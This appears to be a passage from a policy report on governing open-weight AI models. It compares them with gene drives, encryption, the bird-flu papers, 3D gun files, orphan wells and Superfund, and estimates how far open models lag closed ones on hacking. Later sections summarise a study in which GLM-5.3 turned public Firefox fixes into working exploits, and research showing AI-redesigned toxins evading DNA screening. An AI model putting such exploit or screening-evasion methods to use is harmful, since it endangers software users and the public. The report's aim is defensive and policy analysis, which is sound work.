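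A permit system can also fail because people disobey it. In 1997, New Zealand officials refused an application to import a virus that kills rabbits. Within weeks, somebody smuggled it in and farmers spread it across the South Island. The government gave in and legalised its use. The 1996 Act still exempts this virus from the rule that illegally imported organisms count as new. The refusal failed once a few determined people obtained one sample, much as Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 failed once several people had copies.

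### A named holder for modified organisms

In the European Union, a company that releases a genetically modified organism remains responsible for it. Under a 2001 directive, a company that wants to sell a modified seed must submit an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan. Consent lasts up to ten years, after which the company has to apply for renewal. If new evidence of danger appears, the company must immediately take the necessary protective measures and inform the authorities.

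One part of the monitoring checks whether the risks the company predicted are occurring, and the other looks for effects nobody predicted. The second part would be useful for open-weight models, because people may discover new abilities long after release.

The duty to take protective measures would transfer less well to open-weight models. Farmers usually buy modified seed each season, and the authorities keep a register of where they plant it. If the company stops selling the seed, most of the crop disappears within a few years. Zhipu can't withdraw GLM-5.2 this way, because a copy never needs replacing. There is also little evidence of how well the EU's system handles a serious problem, since farmers there have grown only one modified crop commercially in recent years, an insect-resistant maize.

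### Gene drives and the limits of a permit

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. One type copies itself from one chromosome to the matching chromosome, so an animal that inherits it from only one parent passes it to nearly all its young. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

Suppose that a share p₀ of the chromosomes in a population carry a drive that always copies itself. If the animals mate at random and the drive does not affect their survival or fertility, the share after n generations is:

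pₙ = 1 − (1 − p₀)^(2ⁿ)

The share rises from 1% to 72% after seven generations and to more than 99% after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 1%. Real drives spread less predictably, since some reduce fertility and a population can evolve resistance. Even so, in a 2018 experiment at Imperial College London, a drive that caused female sterility spread through two caged mosquito populations and wiped them out within about a year.

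Researchers have so far kept engineered gene drives in laboratories and cages. In 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, called for case-by-case risk assessment before any release and, where appropriate, the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities. They did not adopt a moratorium. They did not settle who should decide on a release that could spread to other countries, or who should pay if it causes harm.

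A named permit holder could monitor the mosquitoes and report problems, but it couldn't recall them. Some scientists therefore want to build limits on spread into the organism. In one design, the gene drive depends on other genetic elements that gradually disappear from the population, so it stops spreading. Another idea is to release a second drive that overwrites the first. The second drive would spread by itself, and no open-weight developer has a correction that can do that. However, it would leave altered genes behind and might also fail.

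### Encryption code in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, US export law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Officials worried that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their messages. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages back into computers, because the export rules were looser for printed books than for disks.

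Other programmers challenged the rules in court. People often cite three appeal decisions from this period for the idea that all code is speech. Krause (2026), a federal appeals judge, reviews these decisions in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* and finds that they are more complicated than that.

- **Bernstein (1999):** A professor needed a licence to publish his encryption algorithm. The majority ruled in his favour because cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to express and test ideas. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute became moot first.
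- **Junger (2000):** Another professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, then sent the case back so that a lower court could weigh the government's reasons for the restriction.
- **Corley (2001):** The defendant had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code can communicate ideas to programmers, but upheld the ban on distributing it because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

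In January 2000, before the courts had settled the matter, the Commerce Department began to let people publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government. American companies had complained of losing sales to foreign competitors, and the code was already available abroad.

Governments have since focused more on companies that handle messages. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, for example, lets ministers order a communications company to keep the ability to remove encryption it applied itself. Such an order works only if somebody runs the service, and people can still encrypt messages with free software before sending them.

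Encryption is an encouraging precedent for supporters of open weights, because it now protects ordinary banking, shopping and private messages. It is weaker evidence that publishing a dangerous model would turn out well, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that builds software exploits can help someone attack others.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011, two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States. They wanted to understand how the virus might start a pandemic, but critics feared that the teams' papers would help someone cause one.

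A US biosecurity advisory board reviewed the papers and, in December 2011, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not enforce its advice, but both journals held the papers while the debate continued.

The plan required a way to give the missing details only to public-health researchers who needed them. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that no practical system existed and favoured full publication after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within about three months.

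The Dutch government instead required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his final paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court later agreed that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the licence was required.

The episode shows how hard it is to withhold part of a result once the work is finished. The researchers, reviewers and editors already had the details, and Fouchier had described his findings at a conference. The episode was a poor test of whether secrecy could have worked, though, because the journals eventually published everything.

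American policy then moved to an earlier stage, the funding of experiments. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments that could make flu and some other viruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of risky proposals before the health department funded them. A funder can refuse an experiment without censoring a paper, and if nobody runs the experiment, there are no results to leak. But this control does not cover privately funded work. The nearest equivalent for AI is deciding before training which dangerous abilities a developer may build into a model. This would help most if it also covered models that the developer intends to keep closed.

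### Files for printing guns

In May 2013, the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable, single-shot plastic pistol. Within days, the US State Department told the company to take the files down because it considered the posting a possible export of weapons data. By then, people had downloaded them about 100,000 times and were sharing them on other sites.

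Defense Distributed sued the federal government in 2015 over the right to publish files for 3D-printing guns. Three years later, the government settled and agreed to let it publish, but several states went to court and a judge blocked the settlement from taking effect. The Commerce Department now requires a licence before anyone posts certain printer-ready gun files on the open internet.

New Jersey acted separately in July 2018, when its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing the files for the state's residents. The company took them off its website and, for the next few months, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November, the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone in New Jersey who was not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. Since 2020, the company has sent files online again, but it screens customers and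 excludes people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. The law has therefore changed how a known company behaves, but it can't remove the copies already in circulation.

The company lost its challenge to the law in February 2026, in a ruling that the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes as unanimous. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not code that is purely functional and has no expressive purpose or use. She compared such code to a car engine. To tell the two apart, a court should look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates.

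The court did not decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed had listed many kinds of file, including plain text about firearms law, without explaining what each one did or which ones the state had banned. Defense Distributed declined an opportunity to add the missing facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling could even help technology companies, since it confirms that some code is protected.

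The appeals court refused to rehear the New Jersey case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, without further proof that it is expressive. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, *No. 26-184*), and the Court has not yet said whether it will take the case. Even if the company wins, the justices could send the case back to a lower court instead of striking down the law (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

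Lawmakers have meanwhile focused more on the gun and the person who makes it. New Jersey's 2018 law also bans unlicensed people from printing firearms. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms, so their sellers need a licence and must check buyers' backgrounds. Legislators in New York and Washington State have proposed requiring manufacturers to build printers that block attempts to print gun parts. This could stop a casual user, but printers are general-purpose machines, and someone who controls one may be able to replace its software.

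### Which precedent fits model weights?

The laws on information and on organisms are each only a partial precedent for model weights. Weights spread much like information. Someone has to copy them, every copy is exact, and borders hardly slow them down. But the case for checking them before release is closer to the case for checking organisms, because the harm depends on what a released thing does afterward.

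| | Released organism | Published code or research | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it spreads | Breeds and moves by itself | People copy it | People copy it |
| What limits it | Climate, food and natural enemies | Interest, skill and materials | Interest, skill and computing power |
| How it changes | Mostly by evolution | People revise or extend it | People retrain it for new purposes |
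| Can anyone remove it? | Sometimes, if they act early | Rarely | Rarely |
| Usual rule before release | Permit, with the applicant providing evidence | Freedom to publish, with exceptions | Tests for the most capable models in the EU, but no permit |

The two bodies of law differ most in who bears the burden of proof. New Zealand can refuse an insect because the applicant has not supplied enough information. A government that wants to stop a publication usually has to justify the restriction, at least where a court treats the material as speech. Whether American courts would treat model weights as speech is unsettled. Under Krause's test, the answer could depend largely on whether people use the weights to communicate ideas or simply to run a model.

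Despite the better record of biological control, permits may not work as well for AI. Organisms released to control weeds are specialists, so a laboratory can test a candidate on the plants most closely related to its usual food. A capable language model is a generalist, so a tester can't list everything it might affect, and a later user can retrain it for a purpose the original test did not cover.

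In New Zealand, full approval of a genetically modified organism covers only the same species with the same modification, so a new modification needs its own approval. A similar rule could apply to AI, but it would be practical only for derivatives that add a dangerous ability to an already capable model.

The cases about information suggest that a late attempt to stop copying is likely to fail, and that governments then look for something scarcer to control. For guns, they turned to the finished weapon, the kit and perhaps the printer. For flu research, they turned to the funding. For AI, they could turn to the computing hardware that Gomes wants to regulate, but running a model keeps getting cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Controls on large machines may therefore delay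 the misuse of a particular model for only a few years.

Weights also leave less work for the user than code or scientific papers do. A reader of the flu papers would still have needed a laboratory and years of training, and someone with the Liberator files still had to print and assemble a pistol. A model can do much of the skilled work itself, as GLM-5.3 did when it turned software flaws into working attacks. The work needed to cause harm with published information has given governments time to regulate laboratories, products and users, and more capable models shorten that time.

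## Who acts and who pays when the responsible party is gone?

When the party responsible for a hazard disappears, a government usually has to deal with the hazard, often with public money. Laws on oil wells, radioactive sources and contaminated land are meant to avoid this through advance payments, registers or action against former owners, with mixed success. Dangerous model weights are harder to clean up because no government can find and delete every copy. Governments can still repair the systems that attackers would target and control the materials that attackers would need. Once the best closed models gain a dangerous ability, governments have only a few months to do this before open models catch up.

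### Oil wells that nobody owns

In the United States, a company that drills an oil or gas well must plug it when production ends. If the company goes bankrupt first and nobody else is responsible, the well becomes an orphan and may leak methane or contaminated water for decades. The National Academies' *Technologies and Practices for Plugging and Remediating Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports just under 118,000 documented orphan wells. Early drillers also left many wells that nobody recorded. The US Geological Survey's *Analysis of the United States Documented Unplugged Orphaned Oil and Gas Well Dataset* cites a 2021 estimate of 310,000 to 800,000 undocumented orphans.

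Oil and gas companies have to post a bond, which High Country News compares to the deposit on a rented home. The government returns the money after the company plugs the well, and keeps it if the company abandons the well. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that bonds on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2018. Cleaning up a well cost from about $20,000 to $145,000, so the average bond covered roughly a tenth of even the cheapest cleanups. The minimum bond amounts dated from the 1950s and 1960s. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management adopted a rule that raised the minimum for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000.

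The bonds that states hold are also low. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, estimates that plugging all 2.6 million documented onshore wells would cost $280 billion, and that these bonds cover less than 1% of that on average. Most of the wells still have owners, so taxpayers will not have to pay the full amount.

The 2021 federal infrastructure law provided $4.7 billion for plugging orphaned oil and gas wells, according to The Daily Climate's *Texas struggles with backlog of unplugged wells despite aggressive plugging program*. That is about $40,000 for each documented orphaned well. Texas plugs more than 1,500 wells a year, yet its count of orphaned wells rose by 37% in the year to April 2026, to over 12,000. In Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*, a campaigner for stricter rules says that companies sell ageing wells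 to smaller firms, which sometimes fail to plug them or go out of business. The state also lets companies postpone plugging indefinitely. IEEFA, an energy research institute, reports that the orphaned wells being added to the state's plugging list are increasingly deep and that the average cost of plugging one is rising quickly.

### The radiation source in Goiânia

Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in the Brazilian city of Goiânia moved and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137. The clinic's licence required it to tell the nuclear regulator, but it did not. In September 1987 two men took part of the machine for scrap, pierced the capsule inside and sold the pieces to a scrapyard. The yard's owner saw that the powder in the capsule glowed blue and shared it with relatives and friends, some of whom rubbed it on their skin.

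About two weeks later, his wife, who suspected the powder was making people ill, took the remains to a health office by bus. A physicist identified the radiation the next day. Four people died, including a six-year-old girl. The authorities checked about 112,000 people, found contamination on or in 249 of them, and removed some 3,500 cubic metres of waste. In 2000 a federal court ordered the nuclear regulator to pay compensation and provide medical care for the victims.

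Governments have since adopted several safeguards. In its 2003 code of conduct, the International Atomic Energy Agency asks countries to keep a national register of the most dangerous radioactive sources. European Union law requires the holder of a high-activity source to provide for its safe management after use, through financial security or an equivalent, even if the holder becomes insolvent. Member states must also have a way to pay for recovering orphan sources. Many scrapyards, steelworks and ports have radiation detectors to catch sources missing from the registers.

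Detectors also miss some sources, as in 1998, when a Spanish steelworks melted a caesium source that its monitoring equipment had missed. The clean-up and lost production cost about $26 million. Still, the layers suit radioactive sources well, because few companies make the most dangerous ones, each has a serial number, and a detector can find it through the wall of a lorry, which it can't do for a file of model weights.

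### How Superfund pursues former owners

The US Superfund law makes companies pay to clean up contaminated land long after giving up control of it. Congress passed it in 1980, after hundreds of families had to leave their homes around Love Canal, an old chemical dump in New York State. The EPA can order a clean-up, or carry one out and recover the cost. It can pursue the site's current owner or operator, anyone who owned or operated it at the time of the dumping, companies that arranged to dispose of their waste there, and transporters that chose the site.

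These parties are liable even if they were careful and the dumping was legal at the time. If nobody can divide the damage among them, any one of them may have to pay for all of it. Suppose ten firms used a dump in the 1960s and only one still exists. The EPA can bill that firm for the whole clean-up, even if its waste was a small part of the total. This raises money but also leads to a lot of litigation, because a firm that pays can sue others for their shares.

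When no responsible party can pay, the EPA uses a trust fund. The state where the site lies normally contributes 10% of the construction cost and takes over the upkeep. Taxes on oil, chemicals and corporate income originally supplied much of the fund, so the industries that created most of the waste also paid for sites with no solvent owner. Those taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress came to finance the fund mainly through general taxation. Congress brought back the chemical tax in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023.

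A similar law for AI could reach a developer that no longer controls any copies, as civil liability already can in some cases. But a cyberattack is often hard to trace to a particular model, whereas chemical waste stays in the ground, where investigators can test it and compare it with old shipping records.

### Why the money set aside is usually too little

Financial assurance is money or a guarantee that a company provides in advance so that some money remains if the company fails. It also gives the company a reason to finish the work, since it wants its deposit back. An insurer or bank that provides the guarantee has a reason to check the company first.

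Governments often set the amount too low because the company feels the cost immediately, while the public may not have to pay for decades. A fixed sum also loses value through inflation, as the federal well bonds did. Raising it later is awkward because a weak company that cannot afford a realistic bond may abandon its wells sooner. Governments can also put off the issue for decades. The 1980 Superfund law required the EPA to demand financial assurance from high-risk industries, but the agency did not propose its first such rule, for metal and mineral mines, until the end of 2016. It then dropped the proposal, and a federal court upheld that decision in 2019.

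The state should collect any money from the developer before the weights are published, while the developer still wants permission or legal protection. Afterwards the state has much less leverage, particularly over a developer that has closed or is based abroad.

### Finding derivatives and sharing reports

Suppose officials learn that a model published six months ago can build attacks on the software that controls water pumps. They cannot recall it, but they can ask the main hosts which derivatives are available, which people download most and which services run them. The answers would leave out private copies, but would still help officials warn companies that have built the model into their products and ask hosts to remove versions made for attacks.

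Such tracking also matters for ordinary faults. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, one unresolved flaw can cause failures in all of them at about the same time.

NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has recommended that the federal government collect evidence on open-weight models, including how far they trail closed ones, and compare that evidence with set thresholds to decide when to change its policy. If officials also agreed in advance on what to do when a model crossed a threshold, they would not have to invent a response after an attack.

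Shared incident reports could fill some of the gaps in tracking. An agency with reports from twenty companies, two hosting services and a security firm may recognise a common method where a single water company may see only a strange intrusion. The agency could then tell other water companies what to repair, even without knowing which model the attackers used. California and the EU collect reports separately, so a pattern that crosses borders could go unnoticed unless they exchange information. Victims would also report more readily if the law limited the use of their reports in lawsuits against them.

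### Repairing systems before attackers reach them

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated cyberattacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

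An experiment by Epoch AI indicates roughly how fast defenders now need to be. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for security fixes before users receive them, and the code can show an attacker where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could have stolen files from anyone who opened the attacker's web page in one of these versions, even if they didn't click on anything.

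Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. But the team had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier tests, so a novice starting from scratch could not have repeated the work for $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about another $100,000 of computing.

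Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install and moving them from test versions to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already issue updates every week, which may still be too slow. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal civilian agencies to repair flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, generally within two weeks for new ones. A government could set similar deadlines for power and water companies, though two weeks now looks long when a model can build an attack in two days. It could also pay the volunteers who maintain much of the free software these companies use.

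### Controlling the physical steps

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs materials as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known pathogen and toxin sequences, and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer got help from an open model, a closed model or a textbook, so they do not depend on controlling any weights.

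Several large DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but other suppliers can choose not to. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would have federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen, and an executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version. A rule tied to research grants does not stop private buyers from using suppliers that do not screen. A law that covered every supplier, and the desktop machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves, would leave fewer ways to obtain DNA without screening.

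AI can also help people evade screening. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening software failed to recognise them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that were most likely to work. It will need more updates as design tools get better.

Hacking has fewer checkpoints of this kind. An attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, so governments have to rely mostly on repairing the targeted systems.

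### How much time is there?

Defenders can start preparing when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and can expect an open model to match it some months later. Britain's AISI describes this lag as preparation time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In July, it estimated the lag at four to seven months for hacking. In October, Barry gave Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, Raschka (2026) estimated a lag of about three months for general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

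| Estimate | Ability measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry for Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. AISI counted from the release of a closed model to the release of an open model with similar results. Raschka counted from the day Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score to 3 December. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

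Epoch AI also measured the lag from the date of its estimate, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for seven weeks. The model scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Measured from the release of the weights in August, the lag was roughly five months, which is within the British range.

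How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall lag of four months in May 2026. The lag was longer for hacking, where closed models had made an unusually large jump in April, and about seven months for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. An overall index averages subjects like hacking with others where open models are closer.

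The choice of tests can also change how far behind open models appear. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. But researchers often run private tests through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and poor hosting may make open models look worse than they are.

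Even the two hacking estimates rest on limited evidence. AISI used 70 short tasks and a smaller number of simulated networks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks had no active defenders. The institute also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Mantell and Stewart note that some of Epoch AI's scores come from only a few tests.

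For a government planning its defences against hacking, about five months is a reasonable working figure for the lag between closed and open models. A later British test is consistent with this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the open model, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Open models can also be cheaper to use. In the July tests, one long attempt cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

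A five-month lag is long enough to find many flaws, as the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview did, but short for replacing old hospital equipment and far too short for passing a law on DNA orders. Governments therefore have to start the slower measures before any model makes them urgent, and use the lag for repairs.

### How large would a bond on release have to be?

A developer could post a bond before publishing a capable model, as drillers do for wells. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) suggests a related approach, in which anyone who releases weights, deliberately or through a leak, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes and have to insure against that liability. Outside evaluators would assess the model, and the insurance would be free if they found no feasible path to a catastrophe. Releasing weights without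 insurance would carry severe criminal penalties.

To set the sum, someone has to estimate the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a formula for expected harm from one kind of attack, with a multiplier for the way a developer releases the model. In simplified form:

E = s × N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that one succeeds, h is the average harm from a success, and s is the multiplier, which equals 1 for a model that the public can use through an API and can be higher for open weights. Suppose a model behind an API enables 1,000 attempts a year that could not happen without it, each with a 2% chance of success, and the average loss from a success is $2 million. The expected harm is $40 million a year. If s were 3 under open release, the expected harm would be $120 million a year.

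Nobody can measure these quantities reliably for a new model, and the choice of s alone could triple the bill. The larger problem is that a bond based on average harm could fall far short in the worst case. A disaster that costs $100 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance each year adds $100 million to the expected annual harm, and a bond of that size would cover 0.1% of the disaster's cost.

The law usually deals with potentially unlimited losses by capping liability. American nuclear operators each buy a fixed amount of private insurance, and after a serious accident all of them must contribute to a shared pool. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for developers of frontier AI, with limited liability that does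 not depend on fault and compulsory insurance. Trout wants insurance to be compulsory because a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one.

Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and advise them on preventing losses. That works for a reactor, which an insurer can inspect every year, and for a hosted model. With open weights, the insurer could inspect the developer's tests before release but could do little about the copies afterwards. Insurers would also know much less about the model than its developer does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites this gap as one reason catastrophe bonds for AI would be hard to price. (Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.) It describes mutual insurance as more promising, because AI companies would cover one another and so have a reason to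 demand better safety practices.

Insurance also depends on liability. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that companies have no reason to insure against harm they don't expect to pay for. If courts decide that a developer isn't liable when a stranger uses its model to commit a crime, the developer's liability insurance may pay the victims nothing.

It is also unclear when the state should return a bond. A driller gets the money back after plugging the well, but nobody can shut down every copy of a published model. The state could hold the bond for a fixed period, such as ten years, or until better open models had made the old one irrelevant. Either end date would be a guess, and a long period would tie up money that a small developer needs.

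### A levy, small developers and foreign releases

A levy is a payment that the developer does not get back. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes compensation funds for different sectors, paid for entirely by the AI industry, with contributions that could reflect each company's risk. Victims would apply to the fund and give up the right to sue if they accepted an award. If the fund did not require proof of which model caused the harm, it could help people injured by an anonymous attacker. According to the National Academies, US states already use levies, in the form of annual fees and excise taxes, to help pay for plugging wells.

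A flat charge on each release would hit non-profit developers hardest. A university that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay from, while a large company could easily afford the charge. It would be better to exempt models that could do little damage even after hostile modification than to exempt every non-profit, because a dangerous model does the same harm whoever publishes it, and a company could release its weights through a friendly foundation. Most academic models would qualify. Someone would have to pay for the evaluation, but a public laboratory could do it free of charge for developers.

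Foreign releases are harder to deal with. An American levy would not apply to a Chinese developer that publishes in China and sells nothing in the United States. The levy would also make American open models more expensive to produce and could push users towards Chinese ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes paying developers instead. The federal government would promise to pay American companies for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, with payment on delivery. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars.

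Hedlin's plan could draw ordinary users and companies to safer models, and it would give the United States something to offer in negotiations with China. It would do less to prevent misuse, because an attacker could still choose GLM-5.3. To succeed, it would also need safeguards that survive tampering, which developers do not yet have for large models.

A broader levy could avoid the problem of foreign developers by charging companies that sell AI services in the country, whether the models they use are open or closed, domestic or foreign. Superfund's chemical taxes similarly cover imports. The levy would raise money for victims and repairs without making publication more expensive. But careful companies would object to paying for careless ones, and individual developers would have little reason to be careful, so mandatory tests before release would have to supply that incentive.

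### Do open models help defenders enough to make up for this?

Supporters of open weights argue that any charge or restriction would also weaken defenders, such as the Hugging Face team that used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. A few weeks earlier, he had claimed that the world would have been more or less fine even if Claude Mythos had leaked in April, on the evidence that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

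He reconsidered after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in the second half of that month. He still largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may understate a costly period of repair. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious page. The surge is ambiguous evidence, because disclosures also come from defenders who find and report flaws.

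The main reply is that attackers and defenders do not benefit equally from the same tool. An attacker needs one working flaw, whereas a defender has to find it, write a fix and get everyone to install it. The Firefox experiment suggests that publishing a fix can help attackers for a few days. Many defenders can get closed models that are stronger than any open one, so an open release may add more to what criminals can do than to what defenders can do. But Hugging Face could not use closed models when it needed them, and small organisations may not qualify for special access.

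Ament and colleagues do not say which side open models favour overall, and the evidence so far does not settle the question. The answer probably depends on how quickly the target can be repaired. Mozilla can send an update to its users within days. But a hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer stopped issuing updates years ago, and a model that finds a flaw in that scanner does little to help the hospital unless somebody pays for a replacement.
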